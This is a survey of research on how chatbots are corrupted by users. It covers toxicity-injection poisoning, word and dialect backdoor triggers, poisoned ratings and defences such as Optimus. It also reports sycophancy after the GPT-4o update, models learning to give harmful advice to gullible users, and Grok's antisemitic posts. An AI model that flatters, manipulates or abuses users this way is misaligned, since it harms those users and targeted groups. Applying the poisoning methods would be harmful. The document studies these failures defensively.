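Meta tested BlenderBot 3 for bias before the launch, but only in limited ways. Shuster and colleagues inserted the names of different groups into the same sentences and checked whether the model assigned some versions a higher probability than others. On average, 74% of the pairs of terms they compared showed a statistically significant difference. Such a difference does not necessarily indicate bias, since a model may assign a term a low probability simply because it is rare. The figure for made-up words was 81%, higher than for religion (76%) or race and ethnicity (71%).

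They also counted gendered words in conversations on the website, where 0.52% of the words were female and 0.41% were male. These shares are fairly close, but they don't measure whether the chatbot insulted one gender more than the other.

Xu and colleagues report no test comparing BlenderBot 3x's replies across social groups, so their results do not show whether retraining reduced inappropriate replies for everyone or whether some groups got more of them. In *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, Meyer (2022), a Fortune journalist in Berlin, worried that letting only Americans use the chatbot would give later versions an American bias.

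The methods that protected BlenderBot 3x from trolls could be unfair to harmless users. When Xu and colleagues trained the full-size model, they discarded good examples from users who had also produced unsafe ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged African-American English or harmless mentions of being gay, as other classifiers have, the filter would have treated some people who wrote such messages as trolls and excluded good conversations with them from the training data. The varied replies carry a similar risk. A Muslim user who mentions being bullied for her religion might be told that talking about Muslims "in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", much as Zo changed the subject. The counterexamples would prevent this only if the classifier had labelled enough conversations like hers as harmless.

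## How much hostile conversation it takes to corrupt a chatbot, 2023 to 2025

BlenderBot 3's records show what members of the public wrote to a chatbot, but Meta could not control how hostile they were. To find out how much abuse it takes to change a chatbot, researchers must train copies of one model on conversations that differ only in the amount of abuse, then send every copy the same messages. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on two small chatbots in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*.

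### Why dialog-based learning copies the human side

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built an early chatbot for dialog-based learning, the cycle of release and retraining that Meta planned for BlenderBot 3. Their "self-feeding chatbot" estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, it saved the user's message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If not, it apologised, asked what it should have said and saved the answer.

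The chatbot saved users' messages but not its own replies, because a model that trains on its own output can reinforce its own mistakes. Hancock and colleagues tested this by having the chatbot pick the right reply from 20 options. A version trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from users raised this to 35.4%, while adding 33,000 of the chatbot's own replies lowered it to 19.3%.

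In Meta's later work on BlenderBot 3x, by contrast, imitating users made the chatbot worse. The results probably differ because the people and the chatbots were different. Hancock and colleagues paid workers to chat naturally with a fairly weak chatbot, so the workers' messages were better to copy than the chatbot's. BlenderBot 3 was a stronger chatbot, and many of its users were abusive.

Training a chatbot to imitate its users' replies also means that attackers can teach it insults. If a chatbot says that it is visiting its grandmother and a user answers, "Old people are useless," the training program stores the chatbot's line as the context and the user's line as the reply to imitate. After retraining, the chatbot might give the same insult to someone who mentions visiting a grandmother. The attacker has no access to the training program and writes only the user's side of the conversation.

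In the experiments by Weeks and colleagues, each stored context covered the last three turns. If a user keeps up the abuse, the context soon contains insults too, and the chatbot learns to answer insults with insults.

Weeks and colleagues left out the check on users' satisfaction, which a cheerful abuser could pass anyway.

### Two chatbots and their simulated users

Weeks and colleagues built one of the chatbots by fine-tuning BART, a general language model with 140 million parameters, on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had fine-tuned on conversations selected for qualities such as empathy and knowledge.

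Using real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots simulated the users. Copies of BlenderBot supplied the polite messages. The abusive messages came from toxic tweets, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, or a general language model instructed to be rude.

For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns. Simulated users wrote half of the turns, which gave 120,000 possible training examples, and each training run used a random half of these examples. The injection rate is the percentage of conversations that the attacker has poisoned with toxic messages, so a rate of 1% means 240 poisoned conversations.

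After one round of retraining, each chatbot answered 1,000 harmless messages and 1,000 toxic ones. The table gives the response toxicity rate for whichever of the three sources of abuse did the most damage, averaged over five runs:

| Injection rate | BART chatbot, harmless messages | BART chatbot, toxic messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
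| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 24.3% | 1.1% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 5.6% | 39.2% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 45.6% |

At an injection rate of 1%, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to toxic messages more than twenty times as often as it did without the attack. A tester who sent only friendly messages would have noticed almost no change.

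Weeks and colleagues attribute the gap to the harmless conversations both models had learned from earlier, which gave them a strong tendency to answer politely. The poisoned examples probably contributed too. When an attacker insults people at every turn, most of the resulting examples already have an insult in the context, and few show a toxic reply to an entirely polite exchange.

Abuse also did more damage when it fitted the conversation. Even at an injection rate of 40%, random toxic tweets raised the rate of toxic replies to harmless messages to no more than 2%. A crowd pasting the same slurs into every conversation might therefore corrupt a chatbot less than one would expect from its size.

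The rates are uncertain in both directions. Weeks and colleagues tuned their toxicity classifier to avoid false alarms, so it had a precision of 95.8% but a recall of only 65.9%. If it was equally accurate on the chatbots' replies, the BART chatbot's true rates at 30% were closer to 32% and 88% than to the measured 22% and 61%. But the toxic test messages came from Reddit threads in which a person had also given a toxic reply, so they were more provocative than most hostile messages.

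### Why BlenderBot resisted better

BlenderBot was more resistant than the BART chatbot, especially to attacks aimed at harmless conversations. At an injection rate of 30%, it gave toxic replies to 7.6% of harmless messages, about a third of the BART chatbot's rate. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's training on empathetic and engaging conversations protected it.

Training a model to follow instructions plausibly makes it harder to corrupt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that raw versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to mirror toxic messages. Versions with this further training did so much less, though they still gave some toxic replies. But nobody had poisoned these models, and a model that starts out politer isn't necessarily harder to corrupt.

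The two chatbots in the poisoning experiment also differed in size and retraining settings. BlenderBot was nearly three times as large. The researchers updated it after every 128 examples and the BART chatbot after every 8, so BlenderBot went through about 2,800 updates and the BART chatbot through 45,000. BlenderBot's learning rate was seven times as high, which partly offsets its smaller number of updates. Because of these differences, it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the empathetic conversations. Isolating their effect would require poisoning two copies of one model that differed only in that earlier training.

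BlenderBot's advantage was also small in some conditions. At an injection rate of 5%, both chatbots gave toxic replies to almost a quarter of toxic messages.

### From simulated users to a public website

The simulated users were either entirely polite or relentlessly abusive, unlike real users. About 10% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 were inappropriate. That category is broader than toxicity, but the figure suggests that a developer who trains on raw public conversations could face an injection rate of roughly 10% without any organised attack.

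Based on the table, BlenderBot would then give toxic replies to about a third of toxic messages. That estimate is probably too high, because Meta's small model became only slightly worse after training on all the users' messages. But Meta measured every kind of fault and used different test messages, so we can't tell from the two results how toxic such a chatbot would become.

Weeks and colleagues also counted poisoned conversations without asking how many users would have to send them. If a company accepted at most ten conversations from each account, an attacker would need at least 24 accounts to poison 240 conversations. For a service that trains on ten million conversations, an injection rate of 1% would take 100,000 conversations and at least 10,000 accounts. Automated agents can hold that many conversations, but the company might notice them. It could also discard messages from users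 with bad records, as Meta's researchers tried. The table therefore shows what happens once the abuse has reached the training data, but gives little indication of how hard it is to get it there.

Weeks and colleagues also describe Tay as a case of dialog-based learning, which Microsoft never confirmed.

### Toxicity that only some users meet

Attackers can also tie toxic replies to a chosen word. At an injection rate of 30%, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to about 90% of harmless messages that contained the word and 3% of those without it. The attack mostly failed on BlenderBot, except when the attacker's messages were repetitive, which would also make them easier to spot.

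Weeks and colleagues used ordinary words with no link to any group as triggers. If the trigger were the name of a religion, the chatbot would abuse its members whenever they mentioned their faith and stay polite to everyone else. If few messages contained the trigger, the attack would barely change the overall toxicity rate.

A dialect, like a word, can trigger offensive output from a model trained on poisoned data. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions and answers, plus some examples that paired African American English with replies expressing racist stereotypes. They then sent the models the same requests in African American English and standard English.

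After training on 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had a toxicity level of 35.1 in its replies to African American English and 4.5 in its replies to standard English, as measured by the Detoxify classifier. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged racial stereotypes in 72% of this model's replies to African American English. It also flagged them in replies from other models that Detoxify had rated as barely toxic.

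The results are too erratic to show how many poisoned examples such an attack needs. The same model scored 16.6 for African American English with 50 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, but only 2.4 with 200. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their evidence for this is poor, since the model with 1 billion parameters scored 66.1 in the same 200-example condition. Their study does provide good evidence that poisoning can hurt speakers of one dialect more than others, although it used examples written for the purpose rather than logs of users' conversations.

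### How far filtering the training data helps

Removing toxic messages before training worked well when the attacker made no attempt to hide them. These are the response toxicity rates at an injection rate of 30%, for the attack that used the toxic chatbot:

| Defence | BART chatbot, harmless messages | BART chatbot, toxic messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
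| None | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| Researchers' own filter | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Perspective as the filter | 0.0% | 10.9% | 1.4% | 10.8% |
| Own filter on training data and replies | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Weeks and colleagues' own filter caught about 96% of the poisoned messages because it was the same classifier they used to select toxic messages for the attack and to score the chatbots afterwards. A company would not have a filter so well matched to its attackers, so Perspective is the fairer test. It removed most of the attack's effect, but the researchers had to lower its threshold because it caught only 17% of the abuse at the recommended setting of 0.9.

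Attackers weaken a filter when they adapt their messages to it. Against these attackers, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 18% of toxic messages even with the strongest defence in the table.

### Optimus

A filter inevitably misses some abuse, and the chatbot learns from whatever remains. The defence described in *Optimus*, from several of the same researchers, tries to counteract the abuse that gets through. It has four steps:

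1. **Flag toxic examples.** The system shows each conversation to Llama 2 Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and asks whether it would be safe to continue. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, the system flags the example.
2. **Replace the reply.** The context stays in the training data, but a harmless reply takes the place of the toxic one. It can be a stock sentence or a sympathetic answer that another model writes for that conversation.
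3. **Fine-tune the chatbot** on the repaired data.
4. **Train on the contrast.** The chatbot learns to prefer each replacement to the toxic reply it replaced.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_h$ the harmless reply and $y_t$ the toxic one. The chatbot $\pi$ gives each reply a probability, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from the end of step 3. Training maximises the average, over all the pairs, of:

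$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the harmless reply becomes more probable than it was in the frozen copy, or when the toxic reply becomes less probable. A smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot differ more from the copy.

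The researchers tested the defence on BART, BlenderBot and a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 30% of the training examples with openly offensive replies. In a separate test, they poisoned 10% with replies that are harder to recognise out of context, such as agreement with a hateful message, prejudiced opinions about a group and indifference to a user at risk of self-harm. The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat then gave toxic replies to toxic messages:

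| Training data and method | Openly offensive | Harder to recognise |
|---|---:|---:|
| No poisoned examples | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced with sympathetic ones | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replacement plus training on the contrast | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Removing flagged examples was not enough. In the openly offensive test, the classifier found about 86% of the toxic examples, which would leave roughly 1,700 of the 12,000 in the training data. Replacing replies works better because it shows the chatbot how to answer a hateful message, which it can apply to messages like those the classifier missed. Meta's small model had also needed an alternative to the replies its training discouraged.

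The defence also worked in the 2023 experiment, against attackers who adapt to filters. With it, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 0.6% of toxic messages, compared with 18% under the older filters and 55% with no defence.

*Optimus* claims that its defence tolerates a classifier that misses up to 85% of one kind of toxicity. This was nearly true for prejudiced opinions and for indifference to users at risk. But when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agreed with hateful messages (the yea-sayer effect), the chatbot's toxicity rate was 46%, compared with 13.1% without poisoning. Agreement was the most common of the three kinds in that dataset, so missing most of it left more toxic replies in the data.

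Quality fell modestly by automatic measures, with Llama 2 Chat becoming somewhat worse at predicting people's actual replies. Training took about twice as long. The researchers did not ask people to rate the conversations, and they did not compare social groups. They call a classifier "biased" if it misses certain kinds of toxicity, not if it unfairly flags some people's language. If the classifier wrongly flagged a gay user's remarks about his life, the last two steps would train the chatbot to prefer a stock answer to a normal one.

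### Larger models

Llama 2 Chat, a larger model with safety training, was not reliably harder to corrupt than BART or BlenderBot. When poisoned with openly offensive examples, it gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages, compared with 23% for BART and 14% for BlenderBot. When the offensive examples were less recognisable, it gave toxic replies to 60%, the lowest rate of the three. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat by a different method, so neither result can be attributed to model size alone.

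In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes more systematically, using 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend.

Bowen and colleagues did not measure toxicity in any of their tests. In the closest one, they trained models on hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that accidentally collects one-sided news articles. GPT-4o, then among the most capable models, also learned a significant bias from such data. If a few dozen slanted answers can teach a model hostility to a politician, they could presumably teach it hostility to a group, but the researchers did not test this.

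Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute have since questioned whether percentages are the right measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a particular phrase, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage.

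Weeks and colleagues could not have noticed this, because they always trained on the same number of examples, so a higher injection rate meant more poisoned examples. But the finding may not apply to general toxicity. Clean text rarely contains the attacker's phrase, so it doesn't contradict what a chatbot learns from the poisoned documents. When a chatbot is learning to insult everyone, every polite conversation is a counterexample, so adding more of them should dilute the abuse.

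This dilution would protect small groups least. Suppose a chatbot trains on a million conversations, of which 100 mention a particular minority. An attacker who adds 250 abusive conversations about that minority has poisoned only 0.025% of the data, but has written more than two-thirds of the conversations that mention the group. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a change of language and harmful requests, but not prejudice, so it is not known whether 250 conversations would be enough to make a chatbot prejudiced.

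## Ratings, memory and public posts in large chatbots, 2023 to 2026

The poisoning experiments mostly tested chatbots that imitate their users' sentences. Recent large chatbots can also change because users rate replies, because the service stores notes about users, or because the chatbot reads users' public posts. A prejudiced user can affect what a chatbot writes in any of these ways, even if no developer uses a prejudiced sentence as a training example.

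Companies train on ratings from the public. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who collect feedback from users as well as paid annotators and periodically update their models with it. OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's replies. Whether a company may train on a particular conversation depends on its terms, the type of account and often a setting the user can change. Even with permission, the company may filter the conversation out or give it very little weight, so it may have little or no effect on the model.

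### How approval can reward agreement with a prejudiced user

Suppose many users write "Old people are useless" to a chatbot, which agrees in 10% of its replies and objects in the rest. Most people who write such a thing like to hear that they are right. Say 80% of them give a thumbs up to agreement and only 30% give one to an objection. Training could then go as follows:

1. The company records each reply with its rating.
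2. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, so it scores agreement at about 0.8 and objection at about 0.3.
3. Further training makes high-scoring replies more probable, but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier version.
4. The company releases the new version and collects ratings of its replies.

In an idealised version of step 3, the odds of agreement change by a factor that depends on the difference between the two scores:

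$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{object})}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{object})}\times\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{object}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the score of a reply, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot differ more from its earlier version. With $\beta=0.25$, the factor is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. One round of training raises the rate of agreement from 10% to 45%, and a second raises it to 86%. This can happen without any of these users trying to corrupt the chatbot. The old people whom the reply insults have no influence on the training unless they are in the conversation.

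Companies normally combine users' ratings with other scores. Suppose a second reward model, trained on the company's own rules, scores the objection 0.6 higher than agreement. If the company adds the two scores together, the objection scores 0.1 higher overall, and one round of training lowers the rate of agreement to about 7%. If the company then doubles the weight of users' ratings, agreement scores 0.4 higher and its rate rises to about 35%. A chatbot can therefore start agreeing much more often even if the company keeps its rule against prejudice.

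### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described a failure of this kind in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After an update, GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means trying to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

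The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

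OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win.

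OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to add tests for sycophancy.

This is good evidence that ratings can contribute to a change in a widely used chatbot, although OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes. It is only indirect evidence about offensive output, because OpenAI reported no measurements of toxicity or of prejudice against any group. A chatbot that fuels a user's anger would presumably also fuel anger at immigrants or women.

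### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested the effect of such training before OpenAI's update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to follow the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

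In one set of conversations, users asked political questions that hinted at their own liberal, conservative, socialist or far-right views. The model already tended to agree with them before this training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with the most extreme views. This is the yea-sayer effect, and it arose without the model imitating hateful sentences from users.

Another set of conversations imitated therapy. The researchers made most users reward good advice, while a small minority rewarded encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. Notes about the users' character described this minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these notes to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful advice almost only to the minority, even when they made up just 2% of users.

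The model could also learn from an arbitrary cue. In a further test, half of the users rewarded harmful advice, and their notes differed from the others' only in saying they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues did not try this with a social group. But if users' religion or dialect predicted their ratings as well as the colour did, training could presumably teach the model to treat users with that religion or dialect worse.

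Ordinary tests missed most of this. Williams and colleagues had the trained models complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and scored the results with Perspective. Training often had no effect on the toxicity scores, and in the version where 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared. The sentences did not come from the users the model had learned to treat badly, so the test never triggered the behaviour. The model's harmful replies were also warm and encouraging, so a toxicity classifier was unlikely to flag them.

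Two remedies worked only partly. Adding conversations from safety training improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned from the remaining borderline cases how to win approval in subtler ways.

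All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which approval and good behaviour conflict. The experiments therefore show what this training can do, but do not estimate how often it does so in commercial chatbots. OpenAI reported a milder version of the same problem despite having many other safeguards, which makes the experiments harder to dismiss as artificial.

### Poisoned ratings

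Some users might also rate replies dishonestly to change the chatbot for everyone. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who could only send messages and rate the answers. They tested the attack on two 7-billion-parameter models and published results for one of them, Zephyr.

When the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings, the rate at which Zephyr chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in a multiple-choice test rose from 5% to as much as 65%. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, much as Souly and colleagues later found for poisoned documents.

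The attack was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 ratings in total, it returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of its open-ended solutions after the ordinary attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

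If Hillel and colleagues are right, prejudice might be easier to teach than a false fact, because a model trained on internet text can already produce insults and stereotypes. But safety training discourages insults far more than a single careless line of code. They measured neither toxicity nor bias, so it is unknown which effect is stronger.

A fault learned from ratings, like any other result of fine-tuning, reaches everyone who uses the model and lasts until the company retrains it or restores an older copy. OpenAI could restore an older copy in about a day because it still had one and quickly recognised the problem. A fault that affects only 2% of users might go unnoticed for much longer. Restoring an older copy leaves the ratings in the company's records, and they could cause the same fault again unless the company changes how it uses them.

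### What chatbots remember

ChatGPT can store a fact at the user's request or when the system infers that the fact will be useful. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as race, religion or health unless the user explicitly requests it. This offers some protection, but ordinary facts can reveal the same information. For example, a note that a user wants recipes for breaking the Ramadan fast suggests that the user is Muslim.

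The user's views may also affect what a chatbot stores in memory. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to get ChatGPT to remember the opinions of imaginary Democrats and Republicans. It stored some opinions, such as support for teaching about reproductive rights, within eight messages. It had not stored opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages, and did so only when the researchers directly told it to. With so few attempts, the difference may be due to chance or wording.

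Many services insert the stored notes into the model's input at the start of every conversation, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. The notes can therefore affect replies to unrelated questions.

### Worse answers for some users

In the names study, one model's replies were more stereotyped when the name came from stored memory. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether stored facts also make replies less accurate. They wrote two versions of 30 user profiles, one with money, education and useful connections and the other with obstacles in the same areas. Fifteen models then answered 33 questions about other people's emotions, such as what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The user's background should not affect the answers.

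These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

For most models, adding any profile reduced accuracy more than changing the profile from rich to poor. Six of the fifteen models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate for disadvantaged users.

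Fang and colleagues also varied religion, gender, age and ethnicity. Several models did worse when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but others did better for some of the same groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse emotional advice to women and non-binary people than to men. These comparisons are hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues describe their reference group as Christian men aged 34 to 65 in one place and as non-religious men aged 25 to 34 in another. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

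Measured bias also depends on how a tester reveals the user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements, such as a note giving the user's gender, produce stronger bias than hints such as a name. Explicit statements are less common in real conversations, so the gaps that Fang and colleagues found with detailed profiles may be larger than those caused by the scattered facts a chatbot remembers about a typical user.

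Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what chatbots leave out by giving five models 100 everyday decisions that involve a hidden danger. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. When the models' memory held neutral notes, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical.

A note that the user becomes anxious about detailed information and is "not good with numbers" raised this rate by 7 to 12 percentage points for three models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The increases for GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. The note did not ask for shorter answers. A user with an anxiety disorder would be getting worse service because of a disability, although answers given with this kind of note often indicated that something had been left out.

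The models could also write such notes themselves. When a user mentioned being anxious and bad with forms during a chat about something like a dinner menu, the models recorded the trait in at least 78% of cases. Four of the five later left out critical information more often on unrelated subjects, but Cahyono found that part of the increase came from having had any earlier chat. In four of the five models, listing the essential points before seeing the user's profile restored more of the missing content than an instruction to be careful did.

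### When a chatbot remembers a prejudice

A user's stored opinions can also affect replies. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a stored belief shapes an answer that should not depend on it. For example, a user might say in March that old people are useless and ask in June how to choose between two job applicants. A filter that checks only new messages would not flag the June question, because it contains no prejudice.

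Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such cases, involving beliefs about work, politics, identity, culture and health. Each model answered every case three times, and a single sycophantic answer counted as failing the case. The median failure rate was about 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 87.5%.

These figures greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use because Pulipaka and colleagues kept only the combinations of notes and questions that a program had found to make models fail. But turning memory off reduced the failures substantially, so the notes caused much of the agreement. The test measured whether models deferred to the user, not toxicity or unequal treatment, and a model could fail by endorsing a user's investment theory.

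Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, measured bias over 100 simulated exchanges between a user and an assistant with memory. Most requests were ordinary problems, but the user added a prejudiced story to up to 30% of them, for example blaming a setback on a colleague's age or nationality. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the assistant to score imaginary people on matters such as salary or creditworthiness. These people differed only in their social group.

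They measure bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. Wan and colleagues measured relative bias with the corresponding variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between their averages, so a rise of 5 would mean that the gap had widened by 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale.

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little even when 30% of requests contained prejudice. DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose by 5.65 with one memory system and by about 2 with two others. Adding only one kind of prejudice also increased bias on other subjects in about 70% of the comparisons. For example, stories about unreliable poor people were often associated with lower scores for racial minorities. Stories about old people tended to reduce other biases, but they made the assistant much harsher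 towards the old.

This bias mainly harms people other than the user. A manager who has complained about older workers for months may later ask the assistant to help shortlist applicants, who will never know what was in its memory. The manager has no reason to object to scores that match his opinions, so the simulated result is worrying despite its artificial set-up.

A general instruction to stay neutral helped only a little. Ma and colleagues had more success with a second model that checked the retrieved notes and labelled prejudiced ones before the assistant used them. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, the increase in bias was 43% to 55% smaller. A small Llama model did not help as a checker, apparently because it failed to detect the prejudice.

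Removing notes is simpler but can make memory useless. In one test, Pulipaka and colleagues used a strict filter that admitted only notes closely resembling the question. Sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% of the cases that needed them.

A fault in personal memory normally affects one user and anyone that user asks for advice about. It lasts until the user or the company deletes the note, and deletion works immediately because the model itself has not changed. The fault is hard to notice because users can't compare their answers with those a stranger would get, and may not remember saying anything that led to the note. Somebody else may also have planted it. In Cahyono's experiments, two of the five models always took a preference against warnings from a web page they had summarised and saved it.

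### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can tag it in a discussion, and it often answers with a public post, as PolitiFact explains. A bad reply can therefore reach many people besides the user who prompted it.

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", CBS News reported. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company promised to monitor Grok constantly and to publish its system prompt on GitHub.

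On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction that weekend telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published instruction also required such claims to be well supported.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely read thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok tagged an account with the surname Steinberg and accused its owner of "gleefully celebrating" the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then wrote of the surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what this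 meant, it said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and produced a series of antisemitic stereotypes.

The accusation also appears to have been false. NPR found what appeared to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the account that Grok tagged seemed to have no connection with the woman.

xAI deleted many of the posts and said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posts on X. For a time, Grok answered only with images or not at all, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*.

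### xAI's explanation and its critics

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July xAI gave a fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The company had tested Grok with different parts of its instructions removed and identified three passages as the cause:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
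- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already said.

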